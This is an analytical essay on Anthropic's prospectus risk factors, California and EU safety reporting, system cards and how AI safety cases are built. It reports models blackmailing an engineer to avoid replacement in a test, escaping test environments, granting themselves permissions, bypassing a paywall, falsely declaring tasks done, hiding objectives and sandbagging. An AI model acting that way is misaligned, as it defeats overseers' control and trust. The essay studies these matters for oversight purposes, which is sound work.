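The most famous warning, about existential risk, is also the least specific. The conditions attached to it, as quoted by Boston 25 News, include AI systems being "misused, replicated, weaponized" or operating with great autonomy. Readers learn little from this about whether Anthropic's current models pose such a danger. According to Nolan, the company also acknowledges that the concern exists "within our organization". That is a present fact, but it is about what people think rather than what the models can do.

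Press accounts of the shutdown-resistance disclosure differ in a way that would matter to a court. CBS News presents shutdown resistance and blackmail as things that models "could" do, while Diario Popular reports the company as saying that it had observed such behavior. Anthropic had observed it by May 2025, when its system card for Claude Opus 4 described a staged test in which the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Saying only that models "could" behave this way would therefore be risky in the Ninth Circuit. Anthropic could reply that investors already had the information because it had publicized the test itself, but it would be simpler to put the result in the prospectus.

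The passage on Claude's role in its own development is much stronger because an investor can follow how the harm would occur. Anthropic states as fact that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It then warns, in words Nolan quotes, that misbehavior in this work could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models". CBS News adds that errors passed on in this way could be "difficult to detect or remediate". A flawed model that helps build and check its successor can pass on its flaw and also fail to catch it.

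Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how far its models' aims match the ones it intended, "may decline as a result". This wording seems too cautious, because if the models are already better at concealment, that ability has already declined unless the tests have improved at least as much. The confidential draft was more direct about a related problem, describing models' potential awareness of being tested as an existing limitation. According to Hindustan Times, the draft also said that new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly during training and may go unnoticed until after release.

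Anthropic's warning about the pace of AI development became more urgent within a week. In its October filing, Anthropic said that AI progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The company admitted that the indicators it uses to track progress may lag, so it might recognize a major acceleration only afterwards. In the November 2 amendment, as Rijo reports, it added that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The addition still describes only a possibility, but Anthropic based it on internal estimates and a written definition. Because its indicators may lag, the company might not know in time that it had met that definition.

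The warning that the whole insurance industry "may" lack capacity is worded as a possibility, but it partly concerns a present fact. Anthropic knows how much cover it has, although nobody can know today whether insurers could pay for a future catastrophe. Shareholders would learn more if Anthropic disclosed that amount than they do from the warning.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic says it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. This describes how releases work now, and the disclosure is useful because it appears in a document for which the directors are personally liable. It is also hard to reconcile with the impression frontier frameworks can give that thresholds settle these questions in advance.

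### The 2026 incidents in the prospectus

In disclosing the July break-ins, Anthropic largely avoids the mistake that Alphabet and Facebook allegedly made. Its filing reports the break-ins in detail as events that had happened and, according to NDTV, says that the company notified everyone affected. The filing does not name the outside parties, so investors cannot judge whether any of them is likely to sue or is an important customer.

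The account also relies on a search for further cases. Anthropic had scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Using Claude was probably the only practical way to read so many transcripts. But elsewhere in the same prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, and that warning applies to searches like this one.

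The prospectus describes other incidents in less detail. According to Diario Popular, Anthropic admits in general terms that its models and those of other companies have evaded network restrictions, given themselves unauthorized permissions and declared tasks finished without checking the results. Investors can learn from this that the behavior occurs, but not how often. The company is more precise about deliberate misuse. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus describes a campaign detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets and broke into a small number of them.

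On October 25, the day before the public filing, Anthropic separately disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall without human authorization to reach voter counts from the state of Georgia. NDTV described the counts as publicly available aggregate figures. The direct harm was small, but the timing shows how quickly a finished risk factor can become outdated.

### The draft, the public filing and SpaceX

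In late September, Reuters reported on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The public filing was longer than the draft, but a slightly smaller share of it covered risk.

| Filing | Pages in the main body | Pages on risk | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, confidential draft | 261 | About 80 | 31% |
| Anthropic, October 26 | 335 | 93 | 28% |
| SpaceX | 277 | About 38 | 14% |

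Some outlets counted 94 pages of risk factors in the October filing, probably because they included a partly filled page. Both versions contain the main existential warning and the references to resisting shutdown and to blackmail, so those passages don't account for the extra 13 pages.

SEC staff may have prompted some of the additions. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that during a confidential review, staff may ask a company to substantiate its claims or expand its discussion of risk. Anthropic amended its draft five times before publishing it. The article cautions that changes can also reflect new events or management's own choices, and in this case there had been many new events.

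SpaceX, which owns xAI, another developer of frontier models, went public in June. It gave about half as large a share of its filing to risk as Anthropic did, but page counts are a poor measure of how much a company has disclosed about any one danger. Much of SpaceX's business is rockets and satellites, whose hazards investors understand better, so the smaller share doesn't show that it was less candid about AI. Anthropic also had to explain an unusual system of control. On the cover of its filing, it describes a special class of shares that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust that can choose a majority of the board. It refers readers to a separate group of risk factors on this structure.

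### AI risk in annual reports

Most of what investors read about AI risk comes from companies that use AI rather than develop it. Those companies' annual reports, filed on Form 10-K, include a section on risk factors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies across five years, using a search for AI-related terms and a close reading of some passages. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. It also found growing attention to fraud, cyberattacks and the technical limits of AI, but many passages were generic or had little detail on how the company was reducing the risk.

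Larger companies mention AI risk more often. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of companies in the index disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Reputational harm was the most frequent concern, at 38%, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Arize AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, found that 281 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, cited AI as a risk in their latest reports in 2024, up from 49 two years earlier.

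These figures cover different companies and years, and the studies define risk disclosure differently, so the figures cannot be combined into a single trend. All of them show a steep rise. Some of it must reflect wider use of AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the number of large companies facing a material AI risk is unlikely to have grown sixfold in two years. Some of the rise probably comes from imitation, because lawyers read one another's filings, and a company that doesn't mention AI after its competitors have done so looks legally exposed.

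The studies measure how often companies mention a risk, which is easier than judging whether a mention is useful. They count a retailer that warns of biased chatbots and a developer that reports a break-in by its own model as one company each. The disclosures most relevant to severe harm are a tiny part of the total.

### What the SEC has done about AI disclosure

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which cannot make rules, recommended guidance on AI disclosure. Under this guidance, companies would say what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and describe how the board oversees its use, if it does. They would also report separately on how AI affects their internal operations and their dealings with consumers, where the effects are material.

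The proposal would make annual reports easier to compare. A common complaint is that "AI" in these reports can mean anything from a spreadsheet tool to an autonomous agent. The proposal would do less to improve disclosure of the hazards in Anthropic's prospectus, because a company could describe its internal operations and consumer products fully without mentioning risks to people who are neither its investors nor its customers.

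The SEC has to respond publicly to the committee but does not have to follow its advice. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argued that existing rules already cover AI because they require companies to disclose whatever is material, and that the SEC should resist writing a new requirement for each new development. In January 2026 he invited comments on revising Regulation S-K as a whole to focus it on material information. A dedicated AI disclosure item looks unlikely while he is in charge.

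Atkins has a point about flexibility. A list of required AI disclosures written in 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots that make things up, and might not have mentioned agents that break out of test environments. The general rules were broad enough to cover both. But they let each company decide what to measure, so nobody can compare Anthropic's rate of serious misbehavior with another developer's.

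### Boilerplate, marketing or information

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's warnings are a form of advertising. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes the charge of "doom marketing", that the company hypes its products by presenting them as dangerously good. The prospectus gives this charge some support. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus therefore presents self-improvement as both a reason to buy the shares and a reason to fear buying them. However, Mowshowitz's complaint that the company played down the danger is roughly the opposite of the marketing charge.

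The State of AI, a trade publication, argues that the risk factors in a prospectus differ from Anthropic's earlier warnings about existential risk. Those warnings helped the company stand out and had little downside, whereas risk factors are legal representations to investors for which it can be held liable.

Legal liability discourages companies from understating risks more than from overstating them. Shareholders sue when a company hid a danger that then hurt them, but they are unlikely to sue because a catastrophe it warned about didn't happen. Liability therefore gives readers little reason to take a general warning of existential risk more seriously. It gives them more reason to trust a claim that four models entered outside systems, since the company would be in legal trouble if the real number were twelve.

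Research on ordinary companies supports this distinction. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often risk factors contained details such as names, dates and amounts. More specific disclosures were associated with stronger market reactions, and analysts were better able to assess the company's risk. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' successive filings from 1995 to 2014. Companies that substantially changed their wording later performed worse than those that repeated it, and investors were slow to notice. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Neither study covers catastrophic risk, where there are no past cases to learn from, but together they suggest reading for details and changes and skimming the rest.

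By that standard, the sentence that Anthropic added on November 2 is better than the famous one about humanity, because it is new and refers to a written definition and to estimates that a court could order the company to produce. It is also good marketing, since many investors would welcome the news that AI is about to speed up Anthropic's research dramatically. Unusually, then, the company could be liable for overstating its progress as well as for understating it. If the estimates showed no such speedup, buyers could say that the company had exaggerated its prospects, and if Anthropic had already met the definition, "may imminently" would be a half-truth.

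## System cards, transparency reports and risk reports

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors about its models but gives little of the evidence behind its decisions to release them. Readers have to look for that evidence in the company's safety documents. SB 53 requires some of their contents, and European regulators receive a fuller version that is not public.

### The report California requires

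SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Most of the required contents are basic: the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

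Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took under their frontier framework. Late amendments exempted smaller developers from this requirement. California Legislature staff called the bill's approach "very light-touch" in their analysis, and the wording supports that description. For example, a company could summarize both an assessment and its result by naming its biology tests and reporting that the model stayed below the threshold.

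A developer can put all of this in a system card. The law firm ZwillGen advised that existing model cards might need more detail to comply, but the act doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report only when they give outsiders access to a model. For models used internally, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's Public Records Act. The law therefore did not require a transparency report on the internal research model involved in the July break-ins.

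Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full text for five years. These rules cover only redactions, so a developer that never included a test score in its summary does not have to explain the omission.

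### The report European regulators receive

A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice must submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company describes the model, its development and its expected uses. It then sets out the risks it identified, how it analysed them, including its assumptions and uncertainties, and its safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs so that officials can see what the model did, which may not be clear from a score. The company also attaches any reports by outside evaluators.

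In the section on reasons for going ahead, which has no equivalent in California, the developer must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, how it made the decision, and what part outsiders played.

The conditions under which the safety argument would fail may be the most useful item in the report. If a developer considers its model safe because the model cannot plan a long laboratory procedure, it has to state that the argument would fail if a model had that ability. Officials then know to look for that ability in the next model. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to document such a justification and the conditions in which it "may no longer hold".

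Very few people can read the full report. The AI Office receives it by the time the model goes on the European market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days if it first submits an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed if the developer chooses, and only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

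OpenAI treats its Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document. That can't be quite right, since California's report has to be public and the Model Report is mostly private. Presumably OpenAI means that a single assessment supports both, with the fuller text going to the AI Office.

### What developers publish

Published cards vary greatly in length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects from bioweapons to whether the model seems distressed. The two are one model in two configurations. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the public and gives vetted users Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards.

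OpenAI writes shorter cards than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called that model's card "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. Google publishes a brief model card and puts its findings on dangerous abilities in a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of Anthropic's card, that Google had withheld many test results for Gemini 3 Pro, and said Anthropic had withheld some of its own.

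Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic makes its overall argument about how dangerous its models are in a Risk Report every three to six months. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the report must cover threat models, evidence, safeguards and past decisions, and must be candid about absolute risk. Otherwise, a company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor already sells one just as dangerous.

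The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the safety work Anthropic intends to do. Anthropic can change the roadmap, though it says it will try not to make it less ambitious. Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which seems fair. A published plan still has some use, because outsiders can later compare it with what the company did.

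Keeping the Risk Report separate from the system cards avoids repetition, because the same monitoring guards against several models. But it also lets Anthropic support a card's most important conclusion with little more than a reference to another document.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same day it released the model. The card's executive summary mixes statements that need very different kinds of support, and the table sorts some of them.

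| Kind of statement | What Anthropic claims | Support given in the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test result | Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card | The company's own evaluations |
| Test result | It refuses malicious agent tasks less often than any other model compared | Tests without the safeguards used in the product |
| Threshold finding | It has CB-1 capabilities, meaning help with known chemical or biological weapons | None needed, since Anthropic assumes the worse case |
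| Threshold finding | It lacks CB-2 capabilities, meaning help with novel weapons | Similarity to Mythos 5.1 and several unremedied weaknesses |
| Forecast | Those weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce experts | An inference from the same tests |
| Overall rating | The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low" | A reference to the August Risk Report |

The test results are the easiest to evaluate, but they still need careful reading. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards that apply when customers use it, so the low refusal rate doesn't describe the product. The rate also indicates how much now depends on those safeguards, because the model itself is more willing to help with malicious requests than the other models in the comparison.

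Anthropic's two findings on weapons have different burdens of proof. Treating Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities commits the company to stronger safeguards, and if that finding is wrong, the main downside is that some harmless biology questions go unanswered. If the company wrongly finds that the model lacks CB-2 capabilities, a serious danger could be left without the safeguards it requires.

Anthropic bases its CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. It says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in its tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that it considered disqualifying in that model. To judge this, a reader needs the Mythos 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier, where Anthropic said it held its judgment "with some uncertainty". The Opus 5.5 finding depends partly on that judgment, but the corresponding passage in the Opus 5.5 summary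 has no such hedge.

The threshold has also changed. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons. It now asks whether the model can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". A model that made a weapons team much faster without replacing its leading scientist could cross the old threshold and stay below the new one. Anthropic's policy describes the change as a revision, but the system card describes it as a clarification. Mowshowitz rightly objected to the second description, because readers who believed it would think that findings from before and after the change were judged against the same threshold.

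Anthropic states the table's forecast in the present tense, which makes it easy to miss. Its tests show that the model made certain mistakes on certain tasks, but Anthropic can only predict whether those mistakes would stop a determined group with months to work, several models and its own scientists. Anthropic also makes a smaller prediction in the summary. It describes its wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) as temporary, so it evidently expects to make its filters more accurate.

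The summary's passage on risk has one sentence on outside evidence, in which Anthropic says that external testing was consistent with its finding that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of development. METR (2026) did its testing unpaid, with ten business days of access and five tasks. It said that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the account of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Someone who read only that the testing was "consistent" might assume it was far more thorough.

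### What "low" means

The overall rating is the hardest statement to check. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated that model's alignment risk as very low, largely by comparing it with Fable 5. Opus 5.5 gets a worse rating, "low", yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it achieved the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioral audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios.

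A rating can get worse while test results improve because it reflects both how the model behaves and how much the company trusts its own methods. The July incidents had reduced Anthropic's trust in its methods. A reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell how much of the change comes from the model and how much from that loss of trust.

The scale is also coarse. In June Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so risk can rise without the label changing. Past ratings are also hard to follow. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it had assessed Fable 5's risk as very low, but gives the risk as "low" in a revised copy of the Fable 5 card.

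Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives the reasoning, basing the case on misalignment on eight main claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The level of risk these claims imply depends heavily on the numbers a reader attaches to the phrases. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, the chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is 0.3%. With 5% and 55%, which are also reasonable readings, it is 2.25%, more than seven times as high.

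In the same report, Anthropic lists its doubts, including that models might have stronger covert abilities or recognize tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude. Claude is a questionable reviewer of an argument about whether Claude can be trusted, but a model might well catch a weak step that the staff missed.

### What an outsider needs to check a test

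STREAM, a reporting standard, gives readers a checklist for tests like these. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in 2025 for evaluations of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model and people each performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. Most of it would apply equally well to tests of hacking or deception.

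Developers often say too little about elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out what a model can do. Testers might give the model better instructions, more tools or extra attempts, or use a version trained not to refuse. If a model completes a difficult step in 20% of single attempts, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can recognize a success needs only one, so a score of 20% means little unless the developer reports how many attempts the model had. OpenAI says it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. That is sensible, but readers can't estimate how far the model's abilities might exceed that bound without knowing how hard the testers tried.

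Companies often give little detail about human baselines as well. A model's score of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is alarming if working virologists score 30%, but much less so if they score 90%. To use the comparison, readers need to know who was tested, how many took part, how long they had and what tools they used. Because experts' time is expensive, companies may compare a new model with the last one instead, which shows whether the risk has grown but not how large it was to begin with.

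Training continues during evaluation, so a company may release a different version of a model from the one evaluators tested. In April 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a leaderboard ranking earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked much lower. Safeguards can also affect results, because a model may score badly on a weapons test only because it refused to answer. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says that its results come from the final version unless it states otherwise, and that it notes which configuration it tested. Other developers could do the same with almost no effort.

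The hardest information to find in these documents is which result would have changed the company's conclusion. For example, Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a covert influence campaign in a simulation. A version without safety training against harmful requests scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people.

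Both are fair criticisms of the test, but Anthropic knew before the test began that the people in it were simulated. If that is enough to set aside a high score, no score could have shown that the model had crossed the threshold, and the test could only have provided reassurance. On the same kind of evaluation, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training scored above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has sometimes assumed the worse of the two possibilities when it faced similar doubt.

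### Transparency scores and missing cards

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering the data, labor and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. For the December 2025 edition, some companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers used an AI agent to help gather public information on the others.

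The 13 companies averaged about 40 points. IBM led with 95, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, came last with 14 each. The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers had since changed many of the indicators and some of the companies they scored.

These scores are a poor guide to whether a company's risk claims are well supported. IBM did well largely by documenting how it builds its models, which is useful to a business customer but doesn't help anyone judge a finding about bioweapons. Anthropic can publish a card of more than 200 pages and still score under 50 because the index counts many things the card barely covers. For example, the card describes the training data only in general terms, as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material.

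In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities. He found that the companies usually published results without adequately explaining why those results supported the conclusion. This is one critic's reading and not a scored audit, but it identifies a failure that a count of disclosures would miss, because a developer could report every score without explaining how any of them supported its claim.

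Some companies have published cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

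Anthropic has had a shorter delay. It released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, but the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model shows that the accompanying report on sabotage risk came out on February 10. Customers were therefore using the model for five days before anyone outside the company could read the argument that it was safe. Also on February 10, Anthropic corrected the card's description of an earlier promise, which had covered "all future models" above a certain capability, to "all future frontier models", saying that this restored the original wording.

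SB 53 would now forbid the longer delays if the models exceeded its computing threshold. But a developer might still argue that an experimental release needs no report yet, because the act doesn't define a "substantially modified" model and exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model.

### What a developer can reasonably withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information to themselves. A transcript of a model failing at a weapons task can reveal which steps are difficult. Test questions that appear online may end up in the training data of later models, which will then score well without being more capable. An account of how testers got past a safeguard shows others how to do it. Developers also have commercial reasons, since the techniques that draw out a model's dangerous abilities often improve its useful ones.

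But little of the information that is usually missing is sensitive in this way. A terrorist would gain nothing from knowing how many attempts a model had, the date of the version tested, how many virologists took the same test, or what score the developer had decided in advance to treat as crossing a threshold. That score could embarrass the company if the model reached it and the company went ahead anyway, but SB 53 does not list embarrassment as a ground for redaction.

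Trade secrets are a harder case, because the developer decides what counts as one and readers cannot see the text it removed. The European arrangement partly solves this by giving the complete report to officials. The AI Office will hold such reports from several competing developers, so it will be better placed than almost anyone to compare their tests. But it must by law protect trade secrets, so if it finds that one company tests far less thoroughly than another, the public may not hear the details.

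## How a safety case is built

A safety case has to explain why the test results support the developer's conclusion, which published evaluations often fail to do. The writer starts with the claim that a system is safe enough and works down to facts that others can check, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The top claim is about an outcome, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released". Buhl and colleagues consider a claim about procedure, such as "we tested this model with the best available methods", insufficient as a top claim because a company can test carefully and still release something dangerous. The top claim holds only in a stated operating context, which covers who can use the model, how they access it and which safeguards are on.

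The writer breaks the top claim into narrower and narrower sub-claims, until they are specific enough for evidence to support them directly. At each level, the writer gives an argument for why the sub-claims, if true, establish the claim above them. The writer also states assumptions and records known doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters.

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) is the simpler of the two common notations. The other, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), has six kinds of element and two kinds of connecting line, one for support and one for context. According to Feakins and colleagues, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014. The table applies both notations to the kind of cybersecurity exercise that went wrong at Anthropic.

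| Part | In CAE | In GSN | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top claim | Claim | Goal | No model can affect a computer outside the exercise |
| Operating context | Wording of the claim | Context | Exercises on the testing partner's standard setup |
| Reasoning | Argument | Strategy | A model can get out only through the network or a person, so rule out each |
| Sub-claim | Claim | Goal | The environment has no route to the internet |
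| Evidence | Evidence | Solution | A record of failed attempts to connect from inside |
| Assumption | Side-claim | Assumption | Nobody changes the settings after the check |
| Recorded doubt | Defeater | No basic symbol | The two companies may understand the setup differently |

The misunderstanding behind the July incidents would have been harder to miss if Anthropic or its partner had needed to produce evidence for the sub-claim about the internet.

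Safety cases rely mainly on two kinds of argument, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, as when a developer argues that a model is safe because it is safe in biology, in hacking and in every other area of concern. It fails if the list is incomplete, or if risks that are tolerable individually add up to one that isn't. For example, ten separate dangers that each carry a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster add up to a yearly chance of about 1%. Substitution replaces something nobody can test with something similar that developers can test, as when they use a practice computer in place of a real one. It fails if the two differ in a way that matters.

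Writers also have to decide how exact the top claim should be. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. No set of model tests could measure a chance that small. The cyber template described below uses the vaguer phrase "no unacceptable cyber risk", because a number would suggest a precision that the evidence can't support. This is more honest, but it leaves the developer a lot of room to decide what counts as unacceptable.

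### Three reasons to think a model is safe

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it.

Inability is the simplest argument, and developers relied on it for most early models. The evidence is a set of tests that the model fails even when skilled people try hard to make it succeed. The argument can stop holding as models improve, even without new training, because users find better prompts and attach better tools. Buhl and colleagues' sketch therefore includes a margin for one year of such improvements, after which the developer must write a new case.

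Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer needs safeguards. Some refuse or block requests from users. Others limit what the model can reach, or monitor it so that someone can step in. The evidence for these safeguards comes from people who try to break them and from records showing that the safeguards were on everywhere they should have been. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that breaking the cyber safeguards on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

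A good safeguard can still have gaps in coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. An argument that assumed complete coverage would have been wrong during those months, however well the filters performed in tests. Safeguards can also fail when a model becomes good enough to get around them or to help its user do so.

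In an argument from trust, the developer claims that the model could cause harm but would not. The developer has to show how the model behaves across many situations, what its training rewarded and, as far as researchers can tell, what goes on inside it. This evidence can become weaker as models become more capable, because a more capable model may recognize a test and behave well only to pass it.

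In practice, the three arguments depend on each other. A monitor is adequate only if the model cannot fool it, and a developer can accept a weak monitor if it has good reason to trust the model. A gain in the model's abilities can therefore weaken several parts of a case at once.

### A worked case for hacking

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents as a proof of concept a template that a developer could use to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

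The safety case first divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones. Because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, the developer instead shows that it will watch for novel attacks, revise the case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency.

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer has to show that the AI cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that an AI that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

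The developer then uses capture-the-flag challenges as proxies for the real attack, with one set for finding weaknesses and another for exploiting them. In an invented example, the first set has 50 challenges, of which non-experts solve 5 without help and apprentices solve 20. If non-experts with the AI solve 12, they have improved a lot but remain below the apprentices, so the claim still holds. The developer also tests the AI as an agent, since an attacker could build one that does better than a person typing questions. If every setup stays below the threshold on both sets, the developer concludes that this attacker gains too little to matter, and repeats the process for the other risk models.

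Each inference can fail, and Goemans and colleagues point out most of the ways themselves.

| Inference | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| None of the listed attacks is a serious risk, so conventional attacks are not | The list omits an attack, perhaps because governments keep the method secret |
| The AI can't help with easy attacks, so it can't help with hard ones | Its abilities are uneven, and it helps experts more than novices |
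| It adds little on the practice tasks, so it would add little in a real attack | The developer chose tasks the AI is bad at, or skills combine in ways that separate scores miss |
| Users stay below the apprentice score, so they stay below apprentice ability | The people who set the baseline differ from real attackers |
| The AI scored low, so it lacks the ability | The testers made too little effort, or the AI underperformed on purpose |
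| The developer is watching for novel attacks, so they are not a serious risk | Harm arrives before the response, or the company is reluctant to withdraw a product |

A wrong baseline can reverse the conclusion. If the apprentices in the example were unusually good and typical ones would solve only 10 challenges, the non-experts who solved 12 with the AI had already passed the threshold. A developer can guard against this error by setting the threshold well below the measured baseline, though this will sometimes mean restricting a harmless model.

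An AI may underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. To guard against this, the template recommends fine-tuning the AI, which means training it further on examples of the task done well. This should make it hard for the AI to keep hiding its ability. But the examples may be poor, and a government's hackers may have better ones, such as a private database of unpublished vulnerabilities. The testers would then underestimate what those hackers could get the same model to do.

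The template measures how skilled an attacker becomes, not how many attacks they can carry out. An AI that let one apprentice carry out as many attacks as a hundred would pass, because the apprentice would be no more skilled. The template also assumes that a human chooses to attack. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought AI systems acting on their own were still a speculative threat and left them for later research. The July incidents involved no human attacker and happened during the same kind of test that the template uses as evidence of safety.

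Frontier models have since passed the ability levels the template assumed. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as very capable at cybersecurity and therefore better at working around restrictions. The company gave access only to a small set of customers. A developer that now claimed its best model could not lift a novice to apprentice level would have to explain how other models had gained access to real companies' systems without help. The template still works for weaker models, and most of the possible failures it lists apply to tests of any dangerous ability.

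### Anthropic's sabotage reports

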